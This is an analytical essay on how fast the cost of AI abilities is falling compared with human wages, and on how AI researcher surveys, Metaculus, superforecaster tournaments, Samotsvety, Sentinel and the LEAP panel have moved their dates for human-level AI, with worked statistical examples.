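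A test with simulated office work gives a similar range. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reran 690 workplace tasks and found that Qwen3.5 beat GPT-4, the best model of 2024, at about one-hundredth of the cost. The cost therefore fell about tenfold a year over the two years between the tests, or four- to fivefold a year counting from GPT-4's release in 2023.

### What customers pay

Bills may not fall even when old abilities get cheaper. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Their data run from February 2024 to October 2026, the longest recent series of the three main studies.

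| What the index follows | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Price per token for a fixed level of ability, speed and other features | −71% |
| Average price per token that customers paid | −17% |
| Price of the same models from one week to the next, weighted by use | +11% |

The first row is equivalent to a 3.4-fold fall each year. The second row shows a much smaller fall because customers kept moving to better models. After a year, they paid almost three times what the previous year's level of ability would then have cost (0.83 / 0.29 = 2.9).

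The last row reflects how rarely companies change the price of a model once it is on sale. Two popular models even became more expensive when their introductory offers ended. The price of a given level of ability falls because new models offer more for the money, so a business that builds a product around one model and never switches will see little of the saving.

Several differences could explain why Zhang and colleagues' rate of 71% is slower than most of Gundlach's. Zhang's index gives more weight to popular models, while Gundlach and colleagues looked for the cheapest. It also treats being open-weight as a fixed feature, so it doesn't count what a customer saves by switching from a closed model to an equally able open one. It tracks prices per token, so it misses changes in how many tokens a task takes. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they can switch easily and pay list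 prices, while large companies often negotiate discounts.

### The best models are getting more expensive to run

The cost of using the *best* available model, however, rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year in Gundlach and colleagues' data, depending on the test. The estimate is rough because only five to seven models set a new record on each test. The cost rose because the amount of computation needed to set a record grew faster than the price of computation fell. If the price falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

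Rising costs don't always make AI less competitive with people. Ord points out that if agents can do tasks three times as long each year and the cost of each task also triples, their cost relative to a human stays the same. But longer tasks can't explain the rising costs in Gundlach's data, because the test questions were the same every year. Adjusting for the higher cost of running the models removes about half of the progress on GPQA, and much less on the mathematics and software tests.

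In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argues that these rising costs will be hard to avoid. Developers make reasoning models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practices on problems with checkable answers and training reinforces whatever worked. RL improves the model's reasoning and teaches it to make good use of much longer chains of thought. Ord thinks most of the benefit has come from the longer chains. In one early case, the RL training added only about 1% to the cost of making the model, but the best results took about 30 times as much computation on every use.

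His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Letting o1 think 100 times longer raised its score on AIME problems from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times more RL training raised its score only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale, the training line is half as steep, so matching the gain from longer thinking would take two 100-fold increases in training, or 10,000 times more.

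RL still looked like a bargain because developers started with so little of it. Ord estimates that by October 2025 they had increased it about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million, which nobody could afford. Ord concludes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that most future gains from RL will require deployment costs to rise "by orders of magnitude".

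Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026. He agreed that more thinking often improves results more efficiently than more RL training, and that a new ability can be expensive at first. But he doubted the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. Training methods also improve. In one study, a newer RL method gained more than twice as much from each increase in computation as an older one, although at a much smaller scale than o1's training. Denain also objected that the cost of any given ability soon falls, and gave the FrontierMath result as an example.

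Ord and Denain can both be right, because they are mostly discussing different costs. Ord addresses how expensive the first human-level system will be, and Denain's reply addresses how long it will stay that expensive. Denain's point matters more for the date of cost parity unless the starting cost is enormous, but Ord's matters more for someone who always needs the best available model and so has to pay again with each new record.

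### What agents cost compared with people

Computing is usually cheap for tasks that agents can already do. In METR's public data, when a model succeeds at a software task near the limit of its time horizon, the tokens typically cost about 3% of what a person would be paid for the same work. That share hasn't risen as models have improved. The tasks are scored automatically, so the figure leaves out the cost of having someone check the work.

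*AutoDataBench* (2026) measured how much it cost AI agents to write tasks for training other models. Each usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69 at September 2026 prices, including what the agent spent on rejected attempts. At $120 an hour, Ord's figure for a software engineer, $27.69 pays for about 14 minutes of work. The full cost was higher, because these figures exclude running the models that tested and judged the tasks.

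Technical details can change such figures more than a year of falling prices does. One model in *AutoDataBench* cost about $747 to run because its cache, which makes it cheaper to reuse text the model has already processed, never switched on. *AutoDataBench* estimates that the model would have cost $168 with a normal cache. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* describes two reviews that disagreed about costs for similar reasons, including how much reasoning each model was set to do and which software ran it.

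Checking and repairs can easily cost more than the computing. Suppose a person would do a job for $100. An agent does it for $5, a reviewer spends $20 worth of time checking it, and 30% of the time a person has to redo the job. The average cost is 5 + 20 + 30, or $55. Most price series would show a $1 agent as an 80% saving, but if it fails 40% of the time, the average cost rises to $61. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of research on agents, warns about this. Another survey, *Work Agents* (2026), adds that two agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human checking to be equally reliable.

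### From 100 times the wage to cost parity

If the first human-level system costs $5,000 per hour of human-equivalent work and the human wage is $50 an hour, the cost has to fall 100-fold to match the wage. The table also shows when the cost would fall to five times the wage, the maximum under the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition of AGI.

| Yearly fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Years until five times the wage | Years until cost parity |
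|---|---|---|---|
| 40-fold | Epoch AI, for GPT-4's GPQA score | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 10-fold | Top of Gundlach and colleagues' range | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 5-fold | Bottom of the same range | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 71% (3.4-fold) | Zhang and colleagues, at fixed quality | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms alone | 2.7 | 4.2 |

The last row is a reasonable guess for a world where chips stop getting cheaper and AI companies keep their profit margins. The 17% fall in the average price paid, which would imply a wait of almost 25 years, is the wrong rate to use here. It reflects customers choosing better models each year, while an employer waiting for parity needs only a fixed level of ability.

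If a system like this appeared at the start of 2030, the four lower rows would imply parity between early 2032 and early 2034. That two-year range is narrow compared with forecasts of when the first system will arrive, which differ by decades. The cost would probably fall in jumps as new models came out, and an employer would have to confirm each time that the cheaper model did the job as well.

A 100-fold fall has happened before, at least in the price per token. The price of matching GPT-4's score fell that much within 14 months on GPQA and within 23 months on MMLU. Epoch AI concluded from such cases that, if the trends hold, any ability AI has today will soon be very cheap.

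### Tests and jobs

These precedents are weaker than they look because they show only that a test score got cheaper. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general ability, met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee. If a model with a high score can't yet do an employee's job, an employer can't use the price of that score to estimate the price of AI that can.

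Questions and answers from old tests also spread across the internet and end up in training data, so a cheap model can match an older model's score without matching its ability. Epoch AI has said that its 2025 price series is probably "unusually vulnerable" to this problem. Newer tests have had less time to leak, but they also have shorter price histories.

Scores can also hide how reliable a model is. In *WorkBench Revisited*, the best model completed 97.7% of the office tasks, up from 43% for the best model in 2024, but still failed about one in forty. That failure rate would be excellent in some jobs, but in others a single email to the wrong person could cost more than a year of computing. The fall in cost from GPT-4 to Qwen3.5 was for a level of performance at which the model failed more than half of the tasks, and few employers would pay for that, however low the price.

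No price series yet covers a system that meets a strict definition of AGI, so the rates in the table are extrapolations from narrower abilities. The first such system might get cheaper faster than these rates, since the cost of achieving the highest scores has fallen fastest, or more slowly if developers can't shrink it much. The starting multiple of 100 is an assumption, and it could be far lower, judging by the 3% figure for current software tasks.

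## How have surveyed AI researchers moved their dates?

People who quote a date for human-level AI most often take it from surveys of AI researchers. The researchers' combined forecast stayed close to 2060 from 2016 to 2022, then fell to 2047 in 2023.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the earlier surveys in 2012 and 2013, asking four groups of experts about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts started a series of surveys in 2016 using the harder HLMI standard. In 2019, a separate team led by the political scientist Baobao Zhang surveyed a new sample and some of the people who had answered in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI Impacts put almost the same questions as in 2016 to new samples in 2022 and 2023.

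| Survey | Who answered | Even odds of human-level AI | Even odds of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups of experts | 2040–2050 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors of papers at two leading conferences | 2061 | 2136 |
| Zhang's team, 2019 | About 300 authors from the same conferences | 2060 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors from the same conferences | 2060 | 2164 |
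| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals | 2047 | 2116 |

Under Müller and Bostrom's definition, the machine could fail at the hardest professions and cost any amount to run, so one would expect the first row to have an earlier date than later rows. The difference doesn't show that experts became more pessimistic after 2013.

From 2016 to 2022 the HLMI date hardly moved, so the expected wait got shorter. *2022 AI Expert Survey Results*, AI Impacts' first announcement, reported that the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. If researchers had kept human-level AI the same number of years away, as Platt accused AI enthusiasts of doing, the date would have moved to about 2067.

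The same announcement gave the 2022 survey's date as 2059, and Grace and colleagues later gave it as 2060. The difference is probably due to rounding, since the survey ran from June to August and a wait of a little over 37 years from then ends around the start of 2060. The drop to 2047 is twelve or thirteen years, depending on the figure used.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and was still preparing the results in late 2025. The subtitle of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", points to another move toward earlier dates. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the survey's median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. (OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the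 Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.) The respondents gave their dates before most of the recent progress in mathematics and coding.

Many writers still rely on figures from the 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field from April, treated that survey as the most recent large one.

More recent studies of researchers' opinions add little about dates. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, who disagreed about timelines. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35% said that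 slower progress would make them more optimistic about the future. The two questions differ, so support for a slowdown may have risen less than these figures suggest. The HLMI dates assume no major disruption to science, so they exclude any slowdown that researchers might help bring about.

### From separate answers to one curve

No respondent to the 2023 survey had to name 2047. AI Impacts calculated it in four steps.

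1. Each person gave three points on a timeline. Half of them gave the number of years until they would put the chance of HLMI at 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.
2. AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a family of lopsided curves with two adjustable parameters. The analysts chose the parameters that minimized Σ(pᵢ − F(tᵢ))², where pᵢ is the probability the person gave for time tᵢ and F(tᵢ) is the fitted curve's probability for the same time.
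3. They averaged everyone's curves. If Fⱼ(t) is person j's probability that HLMI arrives by time t, the group's probability is (1/n) Σ Fⱼ(t).
4. They read off the year in which this average reached 50%.

A few respondents give enormous numbers, which distort the average. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalyzed the 2023 data and found that the average wait until a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

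Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, but so would taking the middle probability, and the two methods can give quite different curves. Suppose three researchers disagree as follows.

| By | Researcher A | Researcher B | Researcher C | Average | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 60% | 10% | 0% | 23% | 10% |
| 2050 | 95% | 40% | 1% | 45% | 40% |
| 2080 | 100% | 75% | 5% | 60% | 75% |

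At first A's optimism pulls the average up, and later C's pessimism holds it down. Adamczewski found the same pattern for every milestone he checked, with the middle curve starting below the average and eventually rising above it.

He preferred the middle curve, though he had very little confidence that it was the better choice. He was more confident about combining the answers about HLMI and full automation. He thought the two questions were about the same thing, and that publishing two results lets readers pick the one they like. Of 20 articles he looked at that cited the survey, seven gave at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the HLMI date.

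| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, averaged curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, middle curve | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His calculation for full automation gives 2110, against the published 2116. The curve is so flat by then that a small difference in method moves the date by years.)

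The same answers can therefore support a headline date of 2047 or 2073. In the last column, the combined 80% date is seven years earlier than the date for HLMI alone, even though adding the later answers about full automation should make it later. This comes from switching to the middle curve, which gives less weight to people like researcher C.

The choice of distribution matters much less. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it usually can't match all three of a person's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance by a certain year, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, but when he replaced them with curves that matched every answer exactly, the group result barely changed.

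He would rather people stopped quoting a single year. A quarter of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more.

How AI Impacts asked for the three points also made a big difference. People who gave years for fixed probabilities put even odds of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put them 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned the two versions at random, so the difference comes from the question, not from who answered it. It is larger than the whole shift between 2022 and 2023. The shift still looks real, because each survey used both versions and even the 34-year answer was shorter than the combined 37 years of 2022. The absolute date is much less secure, since AI Impacts could reasonably have used either version alone.

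### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The biggest effect of wording is the gap between the dates given for HLMI and for full automation, which is hard to explain because occupations consist of tasks. AI Impacts again assigned respondents at random to one question or the other. Adamczewski tabulated the typical answers before any curve fitting, and they were already far apart.

| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
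|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason. They point to two differences between the questions besides the words "task" and "occupation". One is that only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume no major disruption to science. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not much. The HLMI curve reaches 80% in 2110. For the chance of full automation to be only 50% by then, respondents would have to expect about a 38% chance of a disruption that stopped AI for good (0.8 × 0.62 ≈ 0.5). Even then, the chance of full automation by 2047 would be 31%, while the actual forecast doesn't reach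 20% until 2051.

The other difference seems more important. Before asking about full automation, AI Impacts asked people when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and to estimate when that would happen. Full automation can't come before that occupation is automated, so these respondents had just set a late lower limit for their answer. AI Impacts didn't ask the HLMI group to think of the hardest task. A future survey could test this explanation by asking half of the HLMI group to do that first.

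The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *AI Impacts Survey: December 2023 Edition*. He argues that the two dates make no sense together, that researchers were thinking much more clearly about HLMI, and that readers should mostly ignore 2116 except to compare it with earlier answers to the same question. But carelessness alone is a poor explanation, because random mistakes would not put full automation so much later than HLMI in every survey. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

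His preference for the HLMI date has some independent support. AI Impacts also asked researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24-year wait for HLMI and far from 93 years. But this method assumes that people can judge how much distance is left, which is about as hard as guessing the date.

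Respondents may also have been thinking of jobs that people will always want humans to do. The survey told them not to, but the instruction is easy to miss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation as something that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which the question excluded. If professional reviewers of such forecasts can read the question that way, so could someone hurrying through a fifteen-minute survey. For any respondents who did, 2116 would be a forecast of when the technology will be widely used.

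The averaged date also doesn't show how deeply respondents are split. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100, one large group put the chance of full automation near zero and another put it near 100%. The average can therefore cross 50% in 2116 even if hardly anyone expects full automation around that year. The date depends on the relative size of the two groups, which may disagree about AI or just about what the question meant.

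The order of the questions is the best-supported explanation, because it is a known difference and would shift answers in the observed direction. It could be the whole cause only if a few preliminary questions can move an answer by half a century. Adamczewski arrives at 2073 by treating both questions as equally good evidence, which is reasonable given the uncertainty. Someone who thinks the occupation question mostly measured adoption has reason to stay closer to 2047.

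### What researchers expected after HLMI

AI Impacts also asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and, within five years, technological progress becomes more than ten times faster. Of 299 respondents in 2023, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about even odds and 47% thought it unlikely. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty. These answers were the same in 2016 and 2022, so researchers moved their HLMI forecasts much earlier without changing their expectations of what would follow.

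AI Impacts also asked how soon after HLMI machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions, meaning "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and 60% within thirty.

That is surprisingly low. HLMI is by definition cheaper than human workers, and if its cost kept falling fivefold a year, after two years it would cost one twenty-fifth as much. Respondents may have expected the price to stop falling, but more likely they thought about capability and overlooked cost. They may also have missed "more cheaply" in the definition of HLMI, in which case 2047 is partly a forecast of when machines will be able to do everything, regardless of price.

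Field and colleagues found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Still, 20 of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent dangers from AI. Company researchers have better information because they see unreleased systems, but they also chose to work at places that expect rapid progress, and 25 interviews can't separate the two effects.

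### New opinions or new people?

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so its dates could change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose one group of researchers gives a 60% chance of HLMI by 2050 and another gives 40%. If the first group makes up 30% of the field, the average is 46%. If it grows to 60% of the field and neither group changes its forecast, the average becomes 52%, and the headline date, when the average reaches 50%, moves from after 2050 to before it. In all three surveys, respondents with a first degree from Asia did expect HLMI significantly earlier than those with one from North America.

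AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2022, and added three more conferences and a journal in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest. Among people who answered with years, the change from 2022 was also unlikely to be sampling noise (p = 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.0052 for full automation). The field's membership can't have changed very much in the fifteen months between the surveys, so most of the shift is probably a change of mind. ChatGPT, which came out in that interval, is the obvious cause.

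The six years before that are harder to interpret, because the field grew enormously and a stable average could hide large movements in opposite directions. The only direct evidence comes from Zhang's team, which asked some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019. Their combined date for HLMI moved later, from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change wasn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that researchers had come to expect HLMI later. But it also gives no sign that individuals had moved their dates earlier, at a time when language models were already improving quickly.

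Forecasts for particular tasks also moved less than the HLMI date. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers brought 21 of 32 tasks forward and pushed 11 back, for an average change of one year. This is partly because a task expected within a decade can't move thirteen years closer, as the HLMI date did. Of the 18 tasks in all three surveys, researchers in 2023 gave 15 a later date than researchers had in 2016, even though they expected HLMI fourteen years sooner. Some of those tasks may have proved harder than people thought. Even so, it is odd to expect most of these tasks later but HLMI sooner, and it suggests that researchers base their answers about HLMI more on the general mood than on any calculation from specific abilities.

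### Who answers, and who doesn't

AI Impacts found email addresses for 92% of the authors it wanted to survey in 2023, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. It tried paying only some people in a pilot, then offered everyone $50. The response rate was 15%, with 2,778 people answering at least one question. Of those, 95% reached the end of the survey.

A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, doubted that such a survey could represent the field, because researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that just 10% of respondents were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. It also cites an analysis of other surveys, which found that surveys with very long mailing lists could expect a response rate of around 10%. A larger 2025 survey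 of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%.

This is a reasonable defense against the charge that safety campaigners filled in the forms, but its strongest evidence concerns risk. The median chance given for human extinction or something similar was 5% both among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject and among everyone else. That doesn't establish that people who ignored the invitation would have given the same dates as those who answered.

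The known biases in the sample are fairly mild. People with first degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to answer as the average person AI Impacts contacted. Since they expect HLMI sooner, a balanced sample would probably give a slightly earlier date. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer. Seniority had little effect on opinions about extremely bad outcomes, though this finding concerns risk rather than timing.

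Differences that nobody can measure between people who answered and people who didn't could matter more, because 85% of those contacted didn't answer. A ten-point difference between the two groups is plausible. If those who didn't answer would have given HLMI a 40% chance by 2047 instead of 50%, the average for everyone contacted would be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40%, or 41.5%. The HLMI curve rises slowly after 2047, so that 8.5-point drop would probably delay the date of even odds by a decade or so.

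The change between the 2022 and 2023 forecasts is more reliable than either date. AI Impacts recruited people in much the same way both times and got similar response rates, about 17% and then 15%. A constant bias could have made both dates too early or too late, but non-response would have had to change sharply within a year to produce a thirteen-year shift by itself.

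## How have forecasting platforms and superforecasters moved their dates?

The best-known running forecast of AGI is on Metaculus, where anyone can enter or revise a forecast at any time. In 2020 the median answer to its four-part AGI question was about 50 years away. According to 80,000 Hours, the median in February 2026 was 2033, about two years later than it had been a year earlier.

| When people forecast | Median date for the four-part question |
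|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 |
| October 31, 2022 | 2040 |
| Early 2025 | about 2031 |
| February 2026 | 2033 |

About thirty of the forty years' fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, a month after the second row. The October 2022 figure comes from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), which also gives a median of 2028 for Metaculus's easier question about "weakly general" AI. Three years later, that median had moved only to August 2027. So after 2022 forecasters hardly changed their minds about when the easier milestone would arrive. They mostly came to expect a shorter wait between it and the harder one, six years instead of twelve.

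Other forecasters also pushed their dates back in 2025. FutureSearch, a company that tracks published timelines, lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford among them, and found only one person, Benjamin Todd, who moved his date forward that year. Everyone on its list who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Metaculus's forecast of 2033 comes from near the start of this shift, so it is a poor guide to what its forecasters thought by the end of the year.

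### How Metaculus arrives at one date

Each forecaster on a Metaculus date question draws a probability curve. Metaculus averages each person's latest curve, giving more weight to recent ones. Under its long-standing formula, the nth curve, counting from the oldest, has a weight proportional to e^√n.

That formula strongly favors recent forecasts. With 1,800 forecasts, roughly the number on the AGI question, the newest 200 carry about 92% of the weight. Suppose 1,600 people gave AGI a 20% chance by 2035 and never updated their forecasts, and then 200 newcomers gave it 70%. A plain average would be about 26%, but the weighted average is about 66%. The median date therefore moves from after 2035 to before it without anyone revising a forecast.

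The weighting is useful because forgotten forecasts from 2020 would otherwise slow changes in the date for years. But it also means the headline figure mostly reflects recent visitors, and people who follow AI closely probably visit more often. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus's forecasters are already unusually interested in AI. A change in who was visiting could have caused some of the rise in 2025, but I doubt it caused most of it, because several named forecasters moved the same way then.

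### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more controlled exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about catastrophic risks and related questions. The experts specialized in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons in discussion with teammates.

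The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for distant questions it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. It also gave prizes for good written arguments.

The tournament's AGI question was an odd one. It asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed.

| Median chance that Bostrom affirms AGI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
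|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% |

These groups were much smaller than the tournament. At most 32 superforecasters and 15 experts answered, and the last row rests on five people.

A second question asked when "advanced AI" would arrive. Its conditions were much like Metaculus's four, except that the AI had to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* quickly instead of assembling a model car. Superforecasters gave a median of 2060 and experts 2046. Hadshar notes that the tournament's definition is easier to meet than Metaculus's, though 80,000 Hours treats the two as the same. Metaculus's forecast was 2040 on the day the tournament closed, so the twenty-year gap between it and the superforecasters' median if anything understates their disagreement.

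Discussion narrowed the spread of the superforecasters' answers about advanced AI by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting where the group will end up, may have encouraged some of the superforecasters' agreement, but it can't explain why the AI experts moved apart.

After the tournament, the institute sent participants a survey with differently worded questions and no payment for accuracy. The superforecasters' answers for 2070 depended heavily on the wording.

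| Milestone | Superforecasters' chance by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI | about 42% (a straight line between their 2050 and 2100 answers) |
| Cheap AI can fully substitute for human labor, or has a comparable effect | 13% |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year | 3.8% |

Some of this is reasonable, because each milestone in the table is harder than the one before, and the second also adds the word "cheap". But the answers weren't fully consistent. In the same survey, the chance of 15% growth by 2100 was 3%, lower than the chance by 2070, which is impossible. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, but about 38% agreed with a plain statement that it would arise within 50 years. These forecasters seem to have had no settled date in mind and to have partly worked one out from each question.

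The superforecasters' written arguments for later dates included the need for new breakthroughs and the possibility that we live in a simulation where nobody can build AGI. Those who expected it sooner pointed to recent progress and to scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly with more computation. Hadshar also put the superforecasters' views on matters such as hardware prices into Cotra's biological anchors model, which gave a median date of around 2080, compared with Cotra's own median of 2040 at the time.

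### Samotsvety and Sentinel

Samotsvety is a small team whose founders invited people with very strong records on public forecasting sites, some of whom are also superforecasters. The team acknowledges that some members joined through social connections, which tilted the group toward effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI.

In 2022 the Samotsvety forecasting team gave AGI a 32% chance by late 2042 and 73% by 2100. Eight members forecast again on January 21, 2023, and their averages were 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* calls the older figures "a bit lower", but this understates the change, since a straight line between the new 2030 and 2050 figures gives about 50% by 2042, up from 32%. Individual forecasters' median dates ranged from 2034 to 2060.

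Its definition was an AI that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person who was in the top 5% for general knowledge and could consult experts. Members were to follow the spirit of this definition and ignore technicalities.

The update gives several reasons for the change, among them time spent using the latest systems. Members had also come to rely less on base rates and more on imagining progress year by year. One such base rate is Laplace's rule. If something hasn't happened in n years, the rule puts the chance that it happens within the next k years at k / (n + k + 1). Counting from 1956, when AI research began as a field, n was 67 in 2023, so the chance of success was:

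- by 2030: 7 / 75 = 9%
- by 2050: 27 / 95 = 28%

Those are less than half of Samotsvety's figures. The rule's only input about the technology is that it hasn't yet succeeded, so it is a useful check on enthusiasm but a poor way to detect that a field has sped up.

Samotsvety gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, and the tournament superforecasters gave it 1%, in forecasts made less than three months apart. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, but the groups already disagreed before then. Samotsvety had given AGI a 32% chance by 2042 in its 2022 forecast, while a straight line between the superforecasters' answers puts their estimate for that year at about 13%. Both groups had earned their reputations on questions that resolve much sooner, in Samotsvety's case mostly within a year.

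Sentinel, a team that watches for emerging global catastrophes, draws its forecasters from Samotsvety. In spring 2026, five of them forecast when AI would be "much better than the best human at every cognitive task", assuming no catastrophe and no slowdown by governments or the labs. Their medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. Sentinel used the middle one, 2031, as its overall forecast, though it first misprinted this as 2039. The average of the five is about 2036.

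By November, Sentinel's date was about 2028, part of a wave of revisions that *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) covers. If Sentinel used the same five-person panel and method, at least three forecasters must have moved their dates, because a median of 2028 requires three answers of 2028 or earlier, and none were that early in spring.

Many others revised their dates that month after METR reported on the pace of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revisions but thought most were months late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. Mowshowitz also worried that some people were now overreacting, and put the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If Mowshowitz is right that most revisions were late, forecasts can jump suddenly when people decide to believe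 the evidence, well after it became available.

### The LEAP panel

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, questions a standing group of people every month and plans to continue through 2028. When the institute launched it in 2025, the experts were:

- 76 computer scientists, more than half of them professors
- 76 people from the AI industry, 20 of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia
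- 68 economists, most of them professors
- 119 people who work on AI policy

Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer too.

In the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and each group's median estimate of that chance was 80%.

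Allowing for that 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 moves the experts' even odds to about 2057. Their forecast, which assumed that AGI would arrive before 2100, was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 lowers these to 40% and 60%, and a straight line between them reaches 50% in the middle of 2057. The actual curve probably reaches 50% slightly earlier, because it is flattening by then.

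The result is quite sensitive to q.

| Chance of AGI before 2100 | Point needed on the conditional curve | Year of even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2050 |
| 90% | 55.6% | 2053 |
| 80% | 62.5% | 2057 |
| 70% | 71.4% | 2062 |

If the superforecasters' dates are spread out like the experts', their even odds come around 2054.

LEAP has no earlier AGI date to compare with these, but in mid-2025 and again in this wave it asked more broadly how important AI would be by 2040. Answers were on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Newcomers can't explain this rise, as they could a shift on Metaculus, because both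 averages cover the same people. The rise was modest, with 74% of respondents staying within a point of their first answer.

### A vote share reported as a probability

In one of its first questions, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked respondents to predict what percentage of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute announced the 23% as the chance experts gave to rapid progress.

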